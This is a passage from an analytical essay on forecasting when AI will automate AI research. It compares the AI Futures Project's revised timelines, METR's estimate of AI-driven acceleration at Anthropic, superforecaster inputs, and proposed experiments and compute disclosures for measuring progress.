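Suppose a milestone needs a million times today's effective compute, or six more orders of magnitude. This figure is arbitrary. The table also shows the wait if the requirement is two orders of magnitude lower or higher.

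| Growth in effective compute | Four orders of magnitude | Six | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times a year (compute 5, software 10) | 2.4 years | 3.5 years | 4.7 years |
| 15 times a year (compute 5, software 3) | 3.4 years | 5.1 years | 6.8 years |
| 6 times a year (compute 2, software 3) | 5.1 years | 7.7 years | 10.3 years |

Raising software progress from 3x to 10x a year brings the six-order-of-magnitude milestone forward by 1.6 years. Cutting compute growth from 5x to 2x a year, with software progress still at 3x, delays it by 2.6 years.

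Errors about the requirement also shift a forecast less when growth is fast. Underestimating the requirement by two orders of magnitude makes a forecast 2.6 years too early at the slowest growth rate, but 1.2 years too early at the fastest. If AI research accelerated further, the dates of forecasters who disagreed about the requirement would converge. This may partly explain why the AI Futures forecasters' medians, which were more than two years apart in August 2026, all fell in 2027 by November.

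### The AI Futures forecasts since December 2025

The forecasters began with the Automated Coder and later focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with Superhuman AI Researchers would rather rely on them alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder because it also requires good judgment about which experiments to run.

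| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 | not given |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | not given |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 | not given |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

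These are medians, and the ranges around them are wide. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The December model gave later dates, mostly because the forecasters had changed their methods. With Lifland's settings, the median case was five years later. About two of those years came from giving AI a smaller role in research before it could do all the coding, and about one from projecting slower growth in compute and staff. Treating experiment compute as a separate input added another year, and revised estimates, mainly of time horizons, added the rest. Lifland then set his own median more than a year after the model's to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

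In April, new measurements led to earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for three recent models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

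The changes in August were smaller, about eight months for Kokotajlo and six for Lifland, and came with the new ways of setting the requirement. The forecasters also judged that AI was advancing 70% to 90% as fast as their scenario *AI 2027* had predicted, up from about 65% in April.

The November change had a different cause, a METR report estimating that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call the report their biggest single source of evidence. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, a company will have AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

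The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the August ones assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Either assumption could be wrong. The Indian Express reports that Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI.

### From a doubled pace to a 1.7-fold speed-up

Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches crediting AI with 80% of a doubling in the overall pace, measured on a logarithmic scale. METR considers overall paces of 1.3 and 3 times the old one plausible, and the same calculation would give AI speed-ups of 1.2 and 2.4 times for those.

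Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress 1.7-fold is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. How much harder depends on how labour and compute combine. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 · (R&D compute)^0.45. If growth in training compute originally supplied 59% of total progress and stays the same, software would have to improve 2.7 times as fast to raise the overall pace 1.7-fold. With R&D compute also unchanged, that would take about six times as much research labour, or about four times as much if growth in training compute had originally supplied 41%.

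The forecasters' own model had implied that a speed-up this large was unlikely. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of theirs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Either the measurement or the model could therefore be wrong. To see what would follow if the measurement was right, the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched it. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those simulations than in most of the ones that reached 1.7 by November.

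The filtered result rests on a small and unusual part of the original model, so the forecasters compared it with simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's speed-up of software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
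| Extending staff's own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |

The methods give fairly similar dates, but they rely heavily on METR's assessment or Anthropic's own data. If progress at Anthropic was unusual, or its staff overestimated AI's help, several of these dates would be too early for the same reason.

Tadepalli disputes the 80% share. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute also speeds up progress. He estimates that AI's share falls below 50% once this effect is included. A rough calculation shows why. If labour and R&D compute had grown by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain under Greenblatt's formula. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which lowers the speed-up from AI to about 1.4.

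METR's evidence doesn't rule this out, because it excluded faster growth in training compute, not in compute for experiments. Even if AI made the extra chips worth buying, the distinction matters for a forecast of whether the speed-up can continue to grow, because a company can multiply AI researchers much faster than it can multiply chips. A speed-up of 1.4 would also have been less unlikely under the August model, and filtering for it would presumably give a later date than February 2027.

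### Slower forecasts

Others who took METR's findings seriously gave a wider range of dates. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra now works at METR, but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. The newsletter writer thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites a sceptic who thinks the redacted report leaves out too much to support forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

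Naam objects to the measurements. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could do with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would imply. OpenAI reports that the agents' success rate on tasks that take humans four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Together with the figures for two-to-four-hour tasks, this suggests that the 50% horizon rose from roughly 1 hour to a little over 2, doubling about every five months. At that pace it would reach a month of human work in spring 2029, compared with summer 2027 on METR's trend. This is a rough estimate from four percentages, and the kinds of tasks researchers gave the agents may have changed between March and October.

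Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) were far more doubtful in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world about as profoundly.

Replacing all human labour is harder than building a Superhuman AI Researcher or automating white-collar work, because it includes physical work. But this difference in definition is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The participants also answered four years before METR's assessment, so their forecasts don't reflect the capabilities AI has gained since.

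Answers to such surveys can also depend on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Yet machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The tournament produced a similar inconsistency. About 26% of its superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Among its experts, the shares were 36% and 61%.

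### How earlier inputs held up

That tournament can also be used to check the inputs to Cotra's model, because some of its questions covered similar quantities. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and about 30 superforecasters answered each relevant question. The table compares their median forecasts with Cotra's estimates and later evidence, including Epoch AI's trends.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later evidence |
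|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | Above both by 2023 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 7 months at the recent rate |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 to 2.6 years |
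| Time for software to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 4 to 8 months, if efficiency rises 3- to 10-fold a year |

The comparisons are imperfect. Cotra's rates cover 2025 to 2100, so a few fast years can't refute them. The tournament asked for retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Its software question covered only image classification.

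The superforecasters underestimated spending. Their forecast of a $35 million cost that doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $300 million in 2050, less than OpenAI probably spent on its final runs in 2024. Many participants started from current costs and multiplied them by a modest factor, whereas Cotra asked how much companies would be willing to spend if they expected to build something transformative.

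With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date for transformative AI of about 2090 instead of 2050, mainly because they expected slower growth in spending and slower falls in hardware prices. The model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their inputs, but the superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%. The tournament defined transformative AI as world output in one year exceeding 115% of its previous record. Hadshar warns that the participants probably would not have accepted the model's assumptions, so their low estimates don't come only from their forecasts of compute.

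Cotra's largest error was in forecasting software progress, on which she said she had spent very little time. At her rates, software efficiency rises 3- to 8-fold over six years. If it instead triples every year, it rises 729-fold, which makes effective compute about two orders of magnitude larger. Estimates from benchmarks may exaggerate this error, because she expected the broad abilities that transformative AI needs to improve more slowly than performance on narrow tests. Davidson also underestimated how fast compute and software would improve. According to the AI Futures Project, updating these inputs moves his model's date for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

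The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on the brain have a surprisingly good record. That is generous, because Moravec's first date passed without human-level AI, and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have not yet arrived. Better inputs also don't mean that anyone has correctly estimated how much compute human-level AI requires.

Training runs so far have ruled out only the lowest estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI. Grok 4's training run in 2025 used about 500 times the computation that Cotra estimated a human brain performs in thirty years, but did not produce transformative AI. If software improved 3- to 10-fold a year after 2020, matching that run with 2020 methods would have taken between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. The evolution anchor is another 9 to 12 orders of magnitude higher. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and software kept improving at the same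 rate, developers would reach even that level between about 2031 and 2035, but compute growth will probably slow before then.

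## Experiments and disclosures that would answer these questions

Researchers could measure most inputs to a forecast far better than they do now, though nobody can measure how much effective compute a future milestone will need. Current estimates rely mainly on data from models that companies trained for commercial reasons, and outsiders often had to guess how much compute those models used. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned much of what they can from such data through theory and statistics, and would now learn more from controlled experiments. A university could afford some of these experiments, but others need a frontier company's chips or records.

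### Retraining old and new recipes

Researchers could separate the effects of algorithms and data by taking one training recipe from 2020 and one from 2026, then training models with each recipe's algorithms on each recipe's data. They would train all four combinations at five scales, from 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result.

Suppose the new algorithms alone cut the compute needed 5-fold, the new data alone cut it 4-fold, and both together cut it 30-fold. The separate gains multiply to 20, so the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from combining them. Repeating the comparison at each scale would show which of these gains grow with compute.

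Testing at several scales matters because the gain from an improvement may depend on scale. The University of Chicago researchers who wrote for Epoch AI tested improvements on a model with about 165 million parameters, and three of them together gave a 3.5-fold gain. Because they tested only one model size, they relied partly on published work to judge which improvements depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested a range of sizes but stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP. They were short of compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They also took their figure for better data from other studies and left out post-training.

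Extending the comparison between transformers and LSTMs to larger training runs would be fairly cheap. If the transformer's advantage stayed at 26-fold beyond the tested range, an LSTM would need 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the advantage kept growing at the measured rate, the LSTM would need about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Assuming an H100 costs $3 an hour and runs at a third of its peak speed, the larger LSTM run would cost about $7,000. Repeating the test against a transformer trained with 10²⁰ FLOP would cost about $190,000. The LSTM runs would probably cost more than these estimates, because LSTMs process text in order and so use the chips less fully.

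On the same assumptions, the full comparison of four combinations at five scales would cost about $1.1 million. Finding good settings for each combination could make it several times more expensive, and testing each model with and without reinforcement learning would add more. A group of universities or a public computing programme could still pay for it. The researchers should measure both loss and benchmark scores, since better data may improve benchmark scores much more than loss.

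If the new algorithms' curve ran parallel to the old one, as Ord assumes, software progress could more easily continue without growth in training compute. A steeper curve would support the view that compute drives progress.

A large gain from data would be harder to interpret. Ho and Whitfill wrote that such a gain could make a software intelligence explosion less likely, but that AI might also improve data by checking and filtering it. The experiment should therefore separate human-written text from model-generated text, and count the compute used to generate the latter.

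Even the largest of these runs would use only 1/5,000 of the compute estimated for Grok 4, so the experiment could miss improvements that help only at the frontier. Ho and Whitfill accept that testing those improvements would require a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. Ho suspects that some researchers inside the companies may already know some of the answers.

### Giving researchers different compute budgets

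Ho and Whitfill also suggest assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and comparing how much software innovation they produce. In existing data, the laboratories with the most chips may also have the best researchers, and random assignment would help separate the two effects. The experiment could improve on the estimates by Whitfill and Wu, which rely on what four laboratories chose to buy.

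To measure how well labour replaces compute, an experiment has to vary both. AI agents make this practical, because an experimenter can run the same agent many times and buy ten times as much of its work. Each run in a baseline group could use $1,000 of agent work and $1,000 of chip time. Three other groups would get ten times the agent work, ten times the chip time, or ten times both. Fifty runs per group would cost $2.2 million in total.

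If labour and chips have equal weight in the production function, ten times the labour on the same chips multiplies research effort by 1.8 when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, by 3.2 when it is 1, and by 4.6 when it is 2.58. Ten times both inputs always multiplies effort by ten. The group with more of both would therefore show how much extra efficiency a tenfold increase in effort produces, and the group with only extra chips would test whether the weights are equal.

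The experimenters should then use the winning methods to train new models with 100 times more compute than any group had. If the small-budget methods worked as well at that scale as the large-budget ones, a laboratory could learn most of what it needs from small experiments, which would support the view that software can take over. If most of the small-budget methods failed, the compute view would look stronger.

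It would be hard to tell an elasticity of 1 from one of 2.58, because one lucky discovery can change a group's average. Copies of one agent also tend to produce the same ideas, so the trial might understate what a varied team could do. A company could get more realistic results by randomising part of its researchers' chip quotas for several months. This would need no extra chips, but staff would share discoveries across groups, and managers might not want to hold back promising projects.

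One reader of Ho and Whitfill's proposal doubted that such experiments would add to the data already in machine-learning research. But published studies rarely assign budgets at random, so they can't easily separate the effect of chips from the effect of talent. The reader would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its inability to keep learning on the job. That preference is reasonable, because a trial with today's agents reveals little about the work they can't yet do.

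### Publishing compute by use

There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Outsiders who want to know whether capability has outpaced compute must therefore extrapolate compute or trust someone who has seen the figures.

For each released model, a useful disclosure would give the FLOP used for pre-training and for reinforcement learning, including the FLOP used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. It would also list the compute of any larger model that generated training data or served as a teacher. Each quarter, the company would report how it divided its total compute among final training runs, experiments and serving customers. Rough figures would be enough for many purposes, since a factor-of-two error equals about five months of growth in compute at the recent rate. With figures for several models,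 researchers could test Ord's and Epoch AI's estimates of the returns to reinforcement learning, which differ ninefold.

Anthropic has shown that a company can classify its compute by purpose. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that when compute served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. Forecasters need a different split, between experiments and final training, but it would also have to account for work with two purposes. For example, an experiment that becomes part of the final model could count as either.

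Outside auditors could check the figures without releasing them. Chip inventories, cloud invoices and electricity bills show the maximum number of chip-hours a company can have used. The company's job records show what the chips were doing, and the hours in each category have to add up to the total. For a single training run, the auditor can also compare the reported FLOP with the chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.788 million chip-hours, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. That is plausible, at about a third of an H100's peak speed. A rate above the peak would mean that a figure was wrong, and a very low rate would need explaining.

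The auditor could then publish only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether training compute had grown faster than before. METR did something similar at Anthropic and also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If the evaluators reached the same answer separately, the public would depend less on one group's judgment.

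The case against disclosure is that it could help rivals move faster, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions in METR's report. Suppose a leading company revealed that it had moved most of its training compute to reinforcement learning. Competitors would learn which approach it favored, though not how to carry it out, and could skip some failed experiments. If they caught up sooner, the leader would also be under more pressure to hurry.

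This argument is much stronger for the causes of a speed-up than for total compute, which competitors can already estimate from chip purchases and data centres. Publishing figures a year late would remove much of their commercial value, but it would also make them useless for spotting a speed-up as it happens. A reasonable compromise would be to give auditors current figures privately and publish rounded ones later, though the public would have to trust the auditors until then.

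### Capability tests that last

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from reproducing about 20% of the results in CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning published research, to saturating it within fifteen months. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, designers of new reasoning tests must give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models.

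Replacing short tasks with long ones is expensive. At $100 an hour, having three people attempt each of 50 month-long tasks would cost $2.5 million, and models might saturate the test soon afterwards. Benchmarks made of unsolved problems don't require measuring how long people take. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes a collection of open mathematics problems chosen because they may require new ideas. It also describes the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI's work on real freelance projects with human work, and Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. The café is about as realistic as a test can be, but a single business can't establish a trend.

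Testers should run every model at several budgets and report its performance at each one. Budgets of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000 on each of 50 tasks would cost about $560,000 per model. The model should get no signal that it has succeeded. Epoch AI points out that nobody knows the best way to use inference compute, since several cooperating agents may do better than one that thinks for longer. Developers could choose the method as long as the total budget stayed fixed. To measure how training compute affects performance, testers would also have to run these tests on models of different sizes trained with the same recipe.

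Some of the tasks should be ones that developers have had no chance to train on. Epoch AI has found improvement on puzzles from a game it has not disclosed, and models do nearly as well on a large programming test in rare languages as in common ones. But models showed no improvement over 30 plays of a long board game. Ord would have less reason to think that reinforcement learning mostly teaches narrow skills if scores on untargeted tasks rose as fast as scores on targeted ones, and more reason if the gap grew.

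### Tracking automation task by task

Better capability tests still wouldn't show how much research AI actually does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list for tracking this, modelled on a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. It has more than sixty research tasks in six categories, with a rating for each:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
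| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under a person's close direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Completes the task with little or no human involvement |

One category covers operational work, such as watching a training run for problems or keeping a large cluster of chips working. Epoch AI divided a task further if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It was especially careful with tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method, because people disagree about these.

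Anthropic used this scale for its own index of research automation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 examples from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents into 378 kinds of task. Claude investigated how staff did each kind, and a separate Claude grader chose its level on the scale. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

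Other companies could produce a comparable index if they agreed on a task list and let outsiders rate a random sample. The list would also need updating. Epoch AI notes that AI systems doing research might never need to write a memo summarising their results, and might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. A company could report one index for a fixed list and another for its current work.

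Neither index would measure how much time AI saves. A company could measure this by randomly choosing tasks for staff to do without AI. If AI makes people four times as fast, 200 tasks that each take a day with AI would take 600 extra working days without it. METR had trouble recruiting programmers for a trial like this, but an employer could make participation part of the job.

Staff surveys need fewer resources but are easy to do badly. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Work records avoid some of these problems. METR's Amy Deng studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an analysis of OpenAI's Codex project, whose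 contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Both methods mainly cover coding.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies and outside groups also track how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. It also calls for governments to support this work.

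If coding tasks reached level 5 while choosing experiments stayed at level 2, human judgment would probably be holding research back. If nearly every task reached level 4 or 5 and software still improved no faster, a shortage of compute would be a better explanation.

### Laboratories short of compute

Some laboratories have already had to work with fewer chips than their rivals. Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips. Its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 used less powerful ones and took about an eleventh of the chip-hours that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The University of Chicago researchers take this as evidence that better algorithms can produce real advances on limited hardware. They add that DeepSeek's most effective methods work best at large scale.

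The comparison can't show how fast DeepSeek would have progressed alone, because DeepSeek could learn from other laboratories' published methods and may have trained on the outputs of better models. Meta may also have used its chips inefficiently, and the chip-hours don't include DeepSeek's experiments. DeepSeek is famous because it succeeded, so studying only DeepSeek ignores laboratories that ran short of chips and fell behind.

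A better study would list every laboratory affected by a chip restriction or a late delivery before anyone knew how each would perform. It would then compare the change in their rates of software progress with the change at laboratories that got their chips on time. Late deliveries are especially useful because they often have little to do with the quality of a laboratory's research. The analysis would cost little, but only companies and their auditors have the necessary records.

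Distillation would remain the most serious confounder. Researchers could limit it by counting only the capabilities that a restricted laboratory reached before anyone else, when no better model existed to copy. Such cases would be rare, but if restricted laboratories kept reaching new capabilities first, compute would look much less important.

The shortage also has to be long, because in the simple model of a compute slowdown, the growth rate of software efficiency takes about 11 months to halve after experiment compute stops growing. Researchers would therefore learn almost nothing from a brief pause, such as the one in some of OpenAI's training that Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

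### Questions, measurements and results

| Question | Best measurement | Result that would change minds |
|---|---|---|
| How much capability does more training compute buy? | Long, unsaturated tests of different-sized models that share one recipe | Each tenfold increase in compute brings a clearly larger or smaller gain than the last |
| Do reinforcement learning and inference pay off as pre-training did? | Published compute by use, with tests at several budgets on untargeted tasks | Tripling reinforcement learning compute matches tripling pre-training compute, or falls far short |
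| How fast does software reduce the compute needed? | Old and new recipes retrained on old and new data | The yearly gain is clearly near 3-fold or near 10-fold at every scale tested |
| Does software progress depend on growing compute? | The slopes of those recipes' curves up to at least 10²³ FLOP | Recent methods run parallel to old ones, or grow steadily more efficient with scale |
| Can research effort replace compute? | Random budgets of chips and agent work, with the winning methods retrained at larger scale | Ten times the labour on fixed chips gives nearly the gain of ten times both, or almost none |
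| Has capability outpaced compute since 2025? | Audited compute figures from several companies, compared with scores at fixed budgets | Capability growth speeds up across companies while every kind of compute keeps its old pace, or only where compute sped up |
| What would a compute slowdown do? | Laboratories with late chip deliveries compared with those supplied on time | Restricted laboratories keep reaching new capabilities first, or their software progress slows within a year or two |
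| How close is AI to automating its own research? | Task-by-task ratings checked by outsiders, with random tasks done without AI | AI starts to lead the choice of experiments, or stays at level 2 while coding reaches level 5 |
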